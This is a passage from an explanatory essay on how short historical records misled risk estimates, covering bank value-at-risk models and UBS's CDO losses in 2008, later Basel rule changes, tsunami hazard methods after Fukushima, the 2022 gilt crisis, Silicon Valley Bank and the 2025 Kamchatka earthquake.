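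Guttentag and Herring thought that a record of several centuries could give good estimates for a flood that happens every 25 years, provided the land and climate stay the same, but the causes of economic disasters may change from one to the next. They also doubted that competition would correct disaster myopia, because a bank that charges borrowers enough to cover a rare disaster loses business to one that ignores the risk, and the second bank may do well for decades. They conceded that nobody can prove disaster myopia, even after a disaster, because the true probability remains unknown.

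Some bankers may have seen the danger. Haldane recalled a meeting before the crisis at which British officials asked banks why their stress tests were so mild. One banker replied that staff had no incentive to run severe ones. In a shock that bad, they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs whatever they had done, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank.

### How a low VaR leads to larger positions

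Banks also use VaR to limit how much their traders can buy. In 2009, Youngman published charts of the one-day 99% VaR for Canadian shares and corporate bonds, calculated by historical simulation with windows of one, three and five years. With longer windows, VaR fell more slowly in quiet periods and rose less sharply in the crisis.

Suppose a trading desk has a VaR limit of $10 million and the VaR of its shares is 2% of their value, so it can hold $500 million of them. After a quiet year, the VaR calculated from the past year's prices drops to 1%, and the desk can hold $1 billion under the same limit. A 5% fall in prices would now cost it $50 million instead of $25 million. If that fall pushes the VaR up to 4%, the desk has to sell most of its shares to get down to $250 million.

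With a five-year window, the VaR might have moved only from 2% to 1.6% and then to 2.5%. The desk's maximum holding would have gone from $500 million to $625 million and then to $400 million, so the desk would have sold far less. Youngman accepts that a longer window may make forecasts of the next day's risk less accurate, but thinks it could make the financial system safer by discouraging large positions in quiet times.

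If many banks sell at once, prices fall further, VaR rises again and more banks reach their limits. Youngman doubted that firms respond so mechanically, at least in the short run, but saw some evidence of this spiral in the crisis. Danielsson (2000), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, had already warned that market data depend on how participants behave. A record of calm prices is therefore a poor guide to what happens once everyone relies on it.

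*The Turner Review* (2009), a report by Britain's financial regulator, the FSA, concluded that risk to the whole system may be highest when measured risk is lowest. It particularly blamed the practice of measuring risk from only about 12 months of past data. According to its figures for four large banks in 2007, trading assets made up 27% to 57% of their total assets, but the capital requirement for market risk was only 0.1% to 1.1% of the trading assets. A 1.2% fall in the value of those trading assets would have exceeded the requirement at all four banks, although they also held capital against other risks.

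When banks borrowed to buy more securities because their VaR was low, they made a crash both more damaging and more likely. TEPCO's low tsunami estimate also increased its exposure, because it allowed the company to build on lower ground, but digging down the cliff did not make a large earthquake more likely.

Routine checks on banks' VaR models gave no warning of the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large American banks whose models used between one and five years of past data, with an average of about three. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was roughly twice the loss they exceeded on 1% of days, partly because their daily results included fees and other income, which VaR leaves out. By the usual test, the models were too cautious until the crisis began, when exceptions became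 far more frequent at all five banks and came in clusters.

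## Was the short window to blame for the bank losses?

The clusters of exceptions at large American banks suggest that the banks' models were slow to adjust when markets changed. A shorter window would have made the models adjust faster, yet the FSA blamed banks for using windows that were too short.

### Too slow for tomorrow, too short for a crisis

A month after the British report came out, *VaR Is From Mars, Capital Is From Venus* (Finger, 2009) replied that long windows were the problem. Finger worked for RiskMetrics Group, which sold VaR models and stood to lose if regulators abandoned them. His main evidence was the exceptions banks had reported for 2008. The Swiss bank UBS had 50 exceptions to its 99% VaR, when it should have expected two or three, while Bank of America had two. UBS used five years of data and gave every day equal weight, and its annual report warned that this method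 "does not respond quickly to periods of heightened volatility". Bank of America said its model had improved since 2007 because it now updated its data more often.

An invented example shows how much speed matters. Suppose daily returns follow a bell curve, and one morning their standard deviation triples and stays there. The bank calculates its VaR from the standard deviation of past returns.

| Data used | VaR after 50 days, as a share of the correct figure | Exceptions in the first year |
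|---|---|---|
| Five years, equal weights | 38% | 38 |
| One year, equal weights | 54% | 16 |
| Each day counts 6% less than the day after it | 98% | 4 |

The last row uses the weighting that JP Morgan chose for RiskMetrics. The first row is not far from what happened to UBS.

Two banks are weak evidence because their portfolios differed. Finger also concedes that a good score does not mean Bank of America had a calm year. Chiriac and Pohlmeier (2010), in *How Risky is the Value at Risk?*, quote figures for three banks in the third quarter of 2007. Each should have expected fewer than one exception, but JP Morgan Chase had five, Credit Suisse seven and UBS 16.

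The FSA was worried mainly about capital, which has to be in place before a crisis begins. Suppose the standard deviation of daily returns is 2% for four turbulent years and 1% for the quiet year that follows. A model that reacts quickly estimates 1%, which is the better forecast for the next day. A model that weights all five years equally estimates 1.84%. If two banks set their capital in proportion to these estimates, the one using the faster model will have little more than half as much capital as the other when the turbulence returns.

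Finger did not really dispute this. He thought a forecast for the next few days should rise and fall with the market, but capital has to last for quarters or years. He therefore saw a strong case for no longer setting capital as a multiple of VaR, "not because VaR fails to perform as advertised, but because it succeeds". In his view, regulators had tried to use one number for both the short-term forecast and the capital requirement, and it suited neither purpose.

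UBS used a five-year window, which was too long to follow the market in 2008 but too short to include a comparable crisis. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a news article on the bank's own account of its losses, those five years were a time of "relatively positive growth". Doubling the window would probably not have been enough, since the FSA thought that even ten years of data would have failed to show the scale of the risks.

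Chiriac and Pohlmeier tested the effect of window length directly, using three indices of 30 American shares each. They compared data starting in 1987, 1996, 2001 and 2005, and counted exceptions to a 99% VaR between July 2007 and July 2009. The table shows the range across the three indices for two of their models, both of which updated their volatility estimates daily. A perfect model would have exceptions on 1% of days.

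| Assumption about the tail | Data from 1987 | Data from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2.9–3.7% | 2.9–4.5% |
| Extreme value theory | 0.4–1.2% | 1.2–2.7% |

Across all 120 forecasts in the study, the length of the data made no significant difference on its own. Longer data helped when the model used the extra years, which included the 1987 crash, to estimate the tail and relied mostly on recent days to estimate current volatility. Plain historical simulation did badly throughout the crisis. During the crash that began in September 2008, its shorter windows did better than its longer ones because the shorter windows by then contained mostly crisis days.

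This is good evidence that a bank's forecast could have adjusted quickly while still using a long price history. However, the two economists chose the best model after the event, and they tested it on shares with decades of daily prices, which the securities that caused UBS's largest losses did not have.

### A rating in place of a price history

A *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO, is a pool of bonds or loans, often backed by mortgages. The bank that creates it sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the next one up loses nothing until the lowest is gone. The highest tranche, known as super senior, ranks above even other tranches rated AAA, the top credit rating.

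UBS made CDOs and sold most of the tranches to investors. The super senior tranches paid so little interest that few investors wanted them, so UBS kept them. They were worth holding only in very large amounts, and only because UBS could borrow cheaply. When the crisis began, it held about $50 billion of them.

*Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's report on the losses, explains how such a large holding escaped notice. UBS regarded the securities as "VaR neutral", meaning that buying more of them did not raise its VaR. The securities therefore required little capital and did not appear in important internal risk reports. Most of the bank's business lines had no limit on the face value they could hold. Senior managers also saw mortgage positions only after hedges had been subtracted, and some of those hedges covered just the first 2% to 4% of losses.

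The FSA notes that many of the new securities had no historical record. UBS relied on their AAA rating instead, which in effect gave them the history of other AAA-rated assets. Finger describes a common version of this shortcut, in which a bank uses corporate bond yields to represent a mortgage security with a similar rating. He thought wrong or missing risk factors like these had caused the worst underestimates of risk, and that arguments over windows and bell curves had distracted people from this problem.

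A simplified CDO shows why the comparison with company bonds was so misleading. Suppose it owns one tranche from each of 100 pools of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Each tranche absorbs its pool's losses between 6% and 9%. If house prices fall in one region and ten of the pools lose 11%, the CDO loses a tenth of its assets, and its own lower tranches absorb the loss. If house prices stall everywhere and all 100 pools lose 11%, the CDO reaches a cliff edge like the one at Fukushima Daiichi. Everything it owns becomes worthless, and so does its super senior tranche.

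The AAA rating was much less misleading for securities backed directly by mortgages than for the top tranches of CDOs, which fared far worse. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) reports that investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA mortgage-backed securities issued in 2006, although in some deals 70% of the subprime loans ended in foreclosure.

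By mid-2008, UBS had written down its holdings by $42.8 billion. Super senior CDOs accounted for about $21.7 billion of this, more than any other source. The bank's internal auditors had told a risk committee that losses could wipe out the lower tranches quickly. The committee ordered a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived only after the crisis began. UBS had also considered harsher assumptions for its risk models and discarded them as unrealistic, much as TEPCO's staff had doubted their own 15.7-metre result. The shocks in its stress tests came from historical statistics and were far smaller than the actual shocks.

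A better window would have reduced the number of exceptions at UBS, but it could not have revealed the risk of the super senior CDOs, because a model that treats a position as riskless produces the same risk estimate with 50 years of data as with five.

### House prices in the wrong years

The super senior tranches were safe unless house prices stalled or fell across the whole United States at once. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) asked in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* whether investors had misjudged the chance of a fall or the damage it would do.

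The industry's main database of subprime loans contained little from before 1999. Almost all the subprime loans in existence at the time dated from 1998 to 2004, when house prices kept rising. But local property records went back further. In Massachusetts, house prices fell by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992. Almost 5% of people who bought a home there in 1990 eventually lost it to foreclosure, compared with fewer than 1% of those who bought between 1996 and 2002.

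Gerardi and colleagues found that an analyst with only the data available at the end of 2004 could have predicted a large rise in foreclosures, if the analyst had also known the future path of house prices. More surprisingly, Massachusetts data from 2000 to 2004, when prices only rose, implied a similar relationship between falling prices and foreclosures. They attribute this partly to the shape of the curve they had chosen. As in extreme value theory, the estimate beyond the observed data depended on the assumed curve, which in this case happened to be about right.

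Analysts at the time had worked out much the same thing. Foote and colleagues reproduce loss forecasts that the investment bank Lehman Brothers published in August 2005 for a pool of new subprime loans.

| Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 8% or more | 30% | 1–6% |
| Rise of 5% | 50% | 1–6% |
| No change | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall of 5% in the near term | 5% | 17.1% |

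By 2012, the forecast loss on similar loans was about 22%. Lehman's analysts had therefore understood the danger of a fall in prices well, and any mistake they made was in the probabilities. The crash alone does not prove them wrong, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But they gave an 80% chance to house prices growing by at least 5% a year, while the economist Robert Shiller calculated that American house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

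The hedge fund manager John Paulson made $15 billion by betting against subprime mortgages, although he had never traded them before. His firm found that house prices rose by 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000, and by more than 7% a year from 2000 to 2005. It concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their trend. Those growth rates alone imply a fall nearer 25%, but either fall would have been a disaster for the mortgage market.

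Paulson is famous because he was right, but nobody could have been sure in 2005 that he would be. A trend is a useful guide only if prices return to it. Gerardi, Foote and Willen argue in *Reasonable People Did Disagree* that economists gave investors little reason to abandon their optimism. Still, the longer record was public and easy to read, and it made a large fall look much more likely than the recent years did.

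A longer record could also fail when officials used it cautiously. A 1992 law required the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages, to test whether the companies could survive ten years of severe losses. The regulator had to take the worst loss rate from any region with at least 5% of the population and apply it to the whole country. Synolakis and Kânoğlu recommend much the same approach for earthquakes along a coast. Yet in the summer of 2008 the regulator still classed both companies as adequately capitalised, and in September the government had to take control of them. The test allowed for a slump across the whole country, but it still based the losses on the severity of a past slump and the kinds of mortgage people had then.

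### Losses that the market inflicted on itself

UBS staff believed they could sell all $50 billion of their super senior holdings at short notice. But according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, by the end of the boom the CDO business worked only because UBS, Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and similar banks were willing to keep these tranches themselves. The banks that supported the market were the ones that would need to sell. No record of ordinary trades, however long, could show what price the securities would fetch if these banks all tried to sell at once.

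The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin use the term *endogenous risk* for danger that market participants create by reacting to one another. In *Model Risk of Risk Models* (2014), Danielsson, James and colleagues contrast this with the usual statistical assumption that extreme events hit markets from outside, like an asteroid. That assumption holds for tsunamis, but banks' own risk limits help determine how far prices fall.

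A smaller upset in May 2005 shows the mechanism. Investors could buy and sell insurance against defaults by a group of North American companies. The insurance came in layers, like the tranches of a CDO. Many investors sold insurance on the first layer of losses, bought it on the second, and kept the difference in premiums. They seemed well protected because the prices of the two layers had usually moved together, with a correlation of 80% to 90%.

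Then some of them began to close their positions, probably because rating agencies had downgraded Ford and General Motors. Their trades pushed the two prices apart, which caused losses for everyone still in the trade, so more investors got out. Within two weeks the losses were heavy, although the price of insurance on the group as a whole had hardly moved.

Finger argues that no model built on past prices could have predicted losses of that size. This seems right, but other information might have given some warning. The dealers who arranged the trades knew how many of their customers were on the same side. In autumn 2008, a clearing organisation began to publish weekly figures on holdings of such contracts, which gave outsiders some of the same information. Crowded trades had also gone wrong before, notably in 1998, when other investors held many of the same positions as Long-Term Capital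 Management.

Past data can give a rough estimate of how much a bank's risk rises when other banks are also in trouble. Haldane recalculated the VaR of large British banks assuming that other banks were also under stress, and the typical figure rose by around 40%. The calculation still relies on how the banks' share prices had moved together in the past, so it would miss a new connection between them.

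Danielsson and colleagues compared six common ways of calculating risk, using share prices of large American financial companies from 1970 to 2012. On average, the highest 99% VaR for a share was 2.26 times the lowest. On the worst day for a typical share, the highest was 7.6 times the lowest. The methods mostly agreed in calm periods and disagreed most in crises, when banks and regulators needed them. Endogenous risk may be one reason, but the disagreement is not strong evidence for it, since models that respond quickly to new data would also diverge from slower ones after an outside shock.

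The FSA and Finger both accepted that VaR models left out the effects of banks on one another. The FSA suspected that past prices might not yield reliable probabilities for the future under any method. Finger saw this as giving up, and wanted banks and supervisors to look for signs that a trade had become crowded. The events of 2005 support his view, at least where someone can see who holds what, but senior managers at UBS could not see even their own bank's total holdings.

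### Whether anyone wanted a higher figure

All of these explanations assume that banks were trying to measure their risk. But Haldane came to believe the banker who had told British officials that nobody had an incentive to run severe stress tests. When the authorities later asked banks to work through a scenario like the crisis, some said that it would take months. Haldane inferred that they could not have been using such tests to manage their risks, and called the tests "regulatory camouflage".

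On this view, the calm record was more an excuse for the losses than a cause of them. A trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit has no reason to look for a longer record that would shrink his positions. UBS acknowledged in its own report that its pay rewarded short-term profit, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bonus, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The finding deserves some caution, because the investigation drew partly on the bank's own inquiry and the Commission admitted that supervisors had missed the danger too. But the people responsible went on adding super senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher limits, which is hard to explain if they expected a collapse.

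Foote and colleagues make a similar case about the mortgage industry as a whole. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans, and executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put a lot of their own money into two of its funds that failed. If insiders had knowingly sold bad loans to ignorant outsiders, the insiders should have lost least. Foote and colleagues conclude that the main problem was a sincere and widespread belief that house prices would keep rising.

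This is strong evidence against deliberate fraud as the main cause, but weaker evidence against the banker's explanation. He said that nobody gained by finding out how bad a crash would be, not that his colleagues knew one was coming, and people can sincerely hold a belief that they have never had a reason to test. UBS had harsher assumptions and an auditor's warning available but did not act on either in time. Another ten years of prices probably would not have changed its decisions.

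Equally, people with better incentives would still not have known how likely a national fall in house prices was. Lehman's analysts voluntarily published a severe scenario and gave it a one in 20 chance. People seem to have misjudged the probability of a crash because of the record, and their incentives discouraged them from asking what would happen if their estimate was wrong.

Because economists do not know how to predict bubbles, Foote and colleagues recommend making the housing finance system able to withstand large changes in house prices, and they would put this ahead of correcting incentives. But a bank that can withstand a crash has to give up some profit in every year without one, and the banker also said that the government would rescue the banks anyway. If he was right, few banks would choose to give up that profit.

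## Methods that go beyond the record, and how they have performed

If few banks or power companies will voluntarily pay for protection against events they have never seen, regulators have to require it, and someone has to decide how far beyond the record to go. The American rule for nuclear plants, General Design Criterion 2 in *10 CFR 50 App A*, does not specify how far. It requires designers to go beyond the worst recorded event "with sufficient margin for the limited accuracy, quantity, and period of time" of the data. The criterion is still listed in *Appendix A to Part 50*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026.

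The wording describes the problem correctly, but a margin that is ample for a thin tail is almost useless for a fat one. A short record can't show which kind of tail applies, so the size of the margin has to be based on other evidence.

### Older tsunamis in the sand

One remedy is to lengthen the record. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose 2002 method gave TEPCO its 5.7-metre estimate, rewrote that method after the accident. *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016) concedes that the society had used the largest recorded tsunami as its benchmark and had expected users to add new knowledge later.

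Engineers can now supplement the written record with sand left by past tsunamis. They look for places where sand could have settled and survived, then drill down to sediment from the Jomon transgression, a rise in sea level that peaked roughly 7,000 years ago. They date the sand layers, measure the grains, look for material from the sea, and check whether layers at different places match. Storms also carry sand inland, so it can be unclear whether a single layer came from a tsunami.

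By the rule of three, a complete 6,000-year record with no large tsunami would rule out rates above about 1 in 2,000 years, compared with 1 in 133 years for a 400-year record. If only half of all large tsunamis left sand that survived, the limit would be 1 in 1,000 years. Even a complete record of this length could not show that the rate is as low as 1 in 10,000 years.

The presence of sand is therefore much stronger evidence that a large tsunami happened than its absence is that none did. To estimate the earthquake that led to a layer of sand, engineers have to simulate the wave on the coast as it was then. If people have since altered the landscape, the society advises engineers to reconstruct the old one from maps.

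### Earthquakes that no catalogue contains

Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in September 2012. Its *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013) describes the regulator as a central part of the country's response to the accident. An April 2013 outline of its rules shows how much the regulator had changed the choice of design tsunami.

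Under that outline, the Nuclear Regulation Authority requires engineers to consider earthquakes that break the plate boundary all the way up to the trench, as well as landslides and volcanoes. They must also learn from large tsunamis abroad in similar geological settings. If a public body has already assessed tsunamis near the site, the owner must examine why that assessment's assumptions differ from its own and adopt whatever is useful. This rule would have made it much harder for TEPCO to leave the government's 2002 forecast with a committee for years.

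The design tsunami must also run higher than any known from sand deposits or historical records, but the outline doesn't specify how much higher. Owners have to work out the probability of a tsunami larger than the design, and the outline sets no limit on that probability.

The government's 2017 tsunami guide deals with a different weakness of the 2002 method, which assumed that a fault slips by the same amount everywhere. In the largest earthquakes, a small area near the trench can slip much farther than the rest, and this produces a very large wave. The guide from the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion starts from the formula

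M₀ = μ × S × D

where M₀ is the seismic moment, μ is the stiffness of the rock, S is the area of the fault and D is its average slip. In its example for a giant earthquake, a tenth of the area, next to the trench, slips by 4D. Another fifth slips by 2D, and the remaining 70% by only about 0.29D. With an average of 8 metres, the three amounts are 32, 16 and 2.3 metres. Nobody knows beforehand where the largest slip will be, so the modeller moves it along the fault in steps and calculates a tsunami for each position.

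The Headquarters tested this on the 2011 tsunami. It estimated the earthquake's magnitude from the area of the fault and got 9.1, which made the calculated waves too high. With the observed magnitude of 9.0, the calculated heights agreed with the measured ones along most of the coast, but the fit was poor in Fukushima Prefecture. This was an easy test, because the modellers used information that a planner before 2011 would not have had: how much of the fault had broken, how large the earthquake was, and which position of the largest slip best explained the measurements.

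Formulas that link fault size to earthquake size also give only averages. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake broke a length of fault about 2.5 times that expected for its magnitude, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Massive Kamchatka Earthquake Has Extended Rupture That Overlaps 1952 Event*.

### Adding up the possible tsunamis

Both approaches produce scenarios without saying how likely they are. *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis*, which the civil engineers' 2016 method describes alongside its revised standard method, adds the probabilities. The analyst lists the earthquakes that could send a tsunami to the site and gives each a yearly rate. A simulation gives the height of each tsunami, which the analyst spreads into a range to allow for errors in the simulation and for the tide. The rate at which the sea exceeds a height h is then

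Q(h) = Σ (yearly rate of earthquake i) × (chance that its tsunami exceeds h)

and the chance of at least one such flood in a year is 1 − e^(−Q). Plotting this for every height gives a *hazard curve*. Where experts disagree, the analyst weights several curves with a logic tree, as TEPCO's contractor did in 2004.

The allowance for error in simulated heights can affect the estimated risk as much as the earthquakes do. Suppose an earthquake that happens every 500 years on average produces a simulated height of 5 metres. If real heights typically differ from simulated ones by a factor of 1.45, the average for past tsunamis in tests by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, the sea exceeds 10 metres about once in 16,000 years. If the factor is 1.3, it does so about once in 120,000 years. The society considers factors from 1.25 to 1.55.

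The society's method also lets analysts cut off the largest errors, because a real wave cannot be infinitely higher than the simulated one. They can cut at three standard deviations, which for a factor of 1.45 excludes any wave more than about three times the simulated height. When the society compared a simulation of the 2011 tsunami with 2,782 measured heights, a few fell outside three standard deviations and none outside four. The society attributes those few to features of the land too small for the simulation to show.

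The society suggests polling experts to set the weights. Without a poll, analysts can split the weight equally between two views, or 0.7 to 0.3 if the data favour one. If they barely consider a view worth including, they can give it 0.1. The society warns that the weights reflect current opinion and do not directly measure scientific accuracy.

Even a weight of 0.1 can have a large effect. Suppose one view is that an earthquake floods the site once every 500 years on average, and the other is that this cannot happen. With a weight of 0.1 on the first view, the average yearly chance of flooding is 1 in 5,000, already twice the British regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000. When the limit is this low, including the dangerous view at all usually matters more than its exact weight. The result also depends on how analysts summarise the curves. The society says they mostly report percentiles, and in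 this example the median chance of flooding would be zero.

The historical record can also limit the magnitudes a model includes. Large earthquakes that repeatedly broke about the same area off Japan had magnitudes within 0.3 to 0.5 of one another, so the society suggests ranges of that width around a central magnitude. For the 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, which had a magnitude of 7.9, the widest range would stop at 8.3. To include magnitudes near 9.0, the analyst has to add a separate branch in which several segments break together. If they have never done so in recorded history, the analyst can use the rate from a similar coast, calculate one from the movement of the plates, or extrapolate from smaller earthquakes with the Gutenberg-Richter law. These methods can give very different rates. The society also recommends including several possible combinations of segments as separate branches.

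### Making banks remember a crisis

Bank regulators had no equivalent of plate movements to calculate from, so they mostly fixed the severity by rule. In 2009 the Basel Committee added *stressed VaR*, which applies the market moves of a 12-month period of severe stress, such as 2008, to today's portfolio. The capital requirement for a bank using its own model became

capital = max(VaR, 3 × average VaR) + max(stressed VaR, 3 × average stressed VaR)

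with the same ten-day VaR and 60-day average as in the old formula.

Suppose a bank's one-day VaR is $1.7 million and its stressed VaR is $5 million. Scaling both to ten days, multiplying by three and adding them gives a requirement of about $64 million, compared with $16 million under the old formula. If a quiet year then halves the ordinary VaR, the new requirement falls by 13% instead of 50%. Stressed VaR keeps the last crisis in the calculation when markets are calm, but the requirement is still based on a crisis that has already happened.

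In 2013 the committee proposed replacing VaR with *expected shortfall*, the average loss on days at least as bad as the VaR threshold:

ES = average of the losses that are at least as large as VaR

The Basel Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, which averages the losses beyond a threshold, but it also lowered the threshold from 99% to 97.5%. If losses follow a bell curve, the two changes almost cancel out. With a power-law tail, the new figure is about 11% higher than the old one for an exponent of 3 and 26% higher for an exponent of 2, a modest increase given how large the losses beyond the threshold can be.

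Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate, because it depends on the few largest losses in the data. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated it for the five American banks whose VaR models they had studied. Their estimates were reasonably close to the average loss on exception days before the crisis, but too low during it.

The 2013 proposals also called for overlapping windows, in which each ten-day period starts one day after the previous one starts. A single crash then appears in ten periods, which makes the sample look larger without adding much information. Danielsson and colleagues found that with both changes, estimates from common risk models differed three times as much on average as before, mostly because of the overlap.

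Another difficulty is that a security invented in 2020 has no prices from 2008. The final rules let a bank calculate expected shortfall for the stressed period using only the risk factors that have a long enough history, then scale it up:

ES = ES(stress, long-lived factors) × ES(today, all factors) ÷ ES(today, long-lived factors)

If these figures are $20 million, $6 million and $5 million, the result is $24 million. The formula assumes that the newer factors add as much risk in a crisis as they do today. That assumption would have been badly wrong for UBS's super senior tranches.

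The rules partly deal with this by testing whether each risk factor has enough real prices. A factor passes if it has at least 100 in a year, or at least 24 with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. If it fails, the bank must hold capital based on a stress scenario for that factor, or on the largest possible loss if the bank can't justify a scenario to its supervisor. Banks also can't use their own models for CDOs and similar securities. These changes address what went wrong at UBS more directly than the others do. The test's weakness is that a factor can pass with 100 prices from a calm year.

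Countries have been slow to adopt these rules. Japan and Canada began applying them in 2024. In 2025 the European Union postponed them until January 2027, and Britain's regulator proposed delaying the part that covers banks' own models until January 2028. American regulators published a draft in 2023 but had not adopted a final version by the end of 2025.

In a *reverse stress test*, a bank assumes that it has failed and works backwards to find events that could have caused the failure, so it doesn't have to choose a severity beforehand. British regulators have required this since 2010. The test is good for finding dangers that a list of past crises leaves out, but it doesn't show how likely they are, and managers who dislike the result can dismiss it as implausible.

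### Events that were nearly worse

Gordon Woo, who builds catastrophe models for insurers, starts from real events and asks how they could have turned out worse. He calls these worse versions *downward counterfactuals*. The analyst changes something that could easily have been different, such as the time or the wind direction, and works out the new damage. The analyst then makes further changes, each of which must be plausible given the ones before it.

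The tsunami of May 1960, which set the design height at Fukushima Daiichi, would have been a good candidate for this kind of analysis because it did not coincide with high tide. The flooding of the Kalpakkam plant in India in 2004 was a more important precursor because it had already stopped the seawater pumps. An analyst could have asked what a few more metres of water would have done. For Tokai Daini in 2011, the obvious scenario is an earthquake three days earlier, before the owner had finished the wall around the pumps.

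Counterfactuals help most when near misses are common and disasters are rare. If a coast has had ten near misses in a century and each had a 5% chance of becoming a disaster, the expected number of disasters is 0.5, although the record contains none. But the 5% is a judgement, and an analyst who chose 1% would estimate a fifth of the risk from the same history. The method also starts from the record, so it is unlikely to find a disaster unlike anything in the past.

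### The gilt crisis and Silicon Valley Bank

Many British pension funds had borrowed to buy long-term government bonds, known as gilts. When gilt yields rise, prices fall, and the funds have to hand over more cash or bonds as security. They typically held enough to cope with a rise in yields of 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

After the government announced large tax cuts on 23 September 2022, the yield on 30-year gilts rose by well over a percentage point in a few days. The Bank of England found that the rise over four days was more than twice as large as any other four-day rise since 2000. The price of a 30-year gilt falls by very roughly a fifth for each percentage point rise in its yield, so a fund with £100 million of these gilts and £25 million of its own money would have lost all of its own money after a rise of about 1.25 points.

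The funds' buffers look almost adequate against the final figures because the Bank of England stopped yields from rising further. As funds sold gilts to raise cash, they pushed yields higher, which forced more sales. The Bank stopped this spiral on 28 September by promising to buy gilts, and eventually bought about £19 billion. Nobody knows how far yields would have risen otherwise, so future planners would be wrong to treat the largest move on record as the natural limit. The Bank later told these funds to be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, a figure well above the 2022 rise but chosen with it in mind.

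Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 after interest rates rose, the opposite of what the official stress scenario had assumed. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario, published in early 2022, short-term rates stayed near zero and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell to 0.75%. By March 2023, the Federal Reserve had raised its policy rate above 4.5% and the ten-year yield was around 4%.

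The bank had not been large enough for long enough to be required to take the official test. If it had taken the test, its bonds would have gained value, because the scenario was a deep recession with falling interest rates, as in 2008. That scenario was sensible for most banks, but a more severe version would have made the test even less useful for this bank.

The speed of the run was also new. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next morning. A reverse stress test, which works backwards from failure, might well have helped, since it could easily have found the combination of large bond losses and mostly uninsured depositors. However, the bank's own model had already shown in 2022 that the bank was taking too much interest-rate risk. Managers made the risk look smaller by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would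 leave their money in the bank.

### Kamchatka, 73 years later

The earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula on 29 July 2025 tested how well a single great earthquake serves as a guide to the next. It had a magnitude of 8.8 and largely overlapped the area of a 1952 earthquake of magnitude 8.8 to 9.0, according to *Simple unilateral rupture of the great Mw 8.8 2025 Kamchatka earthquake* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026). The 1952 earthquake would have been a good guide to the magnitude of the 2025 one, but the timing was more surprising.

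Many forecasts assume a *seismic cycle*, in which a great earthquake releases the strain on a fault and the plates then need centuries to rebuild it. The plates at Kamchatka converge by about 8 centimetres a year, so the fault should have stored only about 6 metres of slip since the 1952 earthquake. Liu and colleagues estimate that it slipped by up to 14 metres in 2025. Yagi, Fukahata and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle*, found more than 9 metres of slip over a broad area. *The July 29, 2025 Kamchatka Earthquake, MW 8.9*, an analysis of Russian data, also calls the 73-year gap significantly shorter than usual ideas about the cycle suggest.

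The estimated probability of such a short gap depends on the model and on which earlier earthquakes are counted. The Japanese civil engineers' method can treat earthquakes as occurring at random times or in a cycle whose intervals typically vary by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 (e^0.2 to e^0.4). The table applies both models to Kamchatka. The first column of results uses the 215 years between the great earthquakes of 1737 and 1952. The second assumes that an earthquake in 1841 also broke the same stretch, which makes the typical interval about 107 years.

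| Assumption about timing | Chance of a repeat within 73 years, without 1841 | With 1841 |
|---|---|---|
| Random times | 29% | 49% |
| Cycle with variable intervals (0.4) | 0.3% | 17% |
| Cycle with regular intervals (0.2) | 1 in 30 million | 3% |

A model that gives 1 in 30 million for something that then happens is almost certainly wrong. The much larger figures in the second column show how little anyone can learn about a cycle from one or two intervals. The civil engineers' method includes a correction for uncertainty about the true average. With a single interval of 215 years and the wider spread, it raises the chance from 0.3% to about 3%. Assuming that the events happen at random times would have been safer and simpler here.

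Yagi and colleagues think that the 1952 earthquake left a substantial part of the strain unreleased, and note that current forecasts do not account for leftover strain. A rough calculation is consistent with their view. The plates could have stored about 17 metres of slip in the 215 years before 1952, and the 1952 earthquake released 10 to 12 metres at most. Adding the 6 metres stored since then to the remainder gives 11 to 13 metres, close to the peak slip in 2025. The calculation assumes that the fault was fully locked throughout and that no earthquake in between released much strain, so it shows only that the explanation is plausible.

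The 1952 earthquake was also an imperfect guide to the 2025 tsunami, which was weaker in Hawaii than the one in 1952. Liu and colleagues think this means the fault slipped in a different pattern, and find that most of the slip in 2025 was 15 to 30 kilometres deep, with little near the trench. Yagi and colleagues are more cautious about Hawaii because the measuring sites there have changed. At other places, they found that the waves had broadly similar shapes for the first hour and were slightly larger in 1952. Either way, a town that had prepared for the 1952 tsunami would probably have been safe in 2025, unless it had left the work unfinished because it expected to have another century.

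The earthquake suits Woo's method because the same magnitude with more slip near the trench could have caused a larger tsunami. The earthquake also shows how uncertain such calculations are. One US Geological Survey model had a peak slip of more than 40 metres, and when Liu and colleagues used it to simulate the tsunami, the waves were far too high. Scientists had the seismic readings when they made that model, and a planner working before an earthquake has much less information.

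### Where to stop imagining

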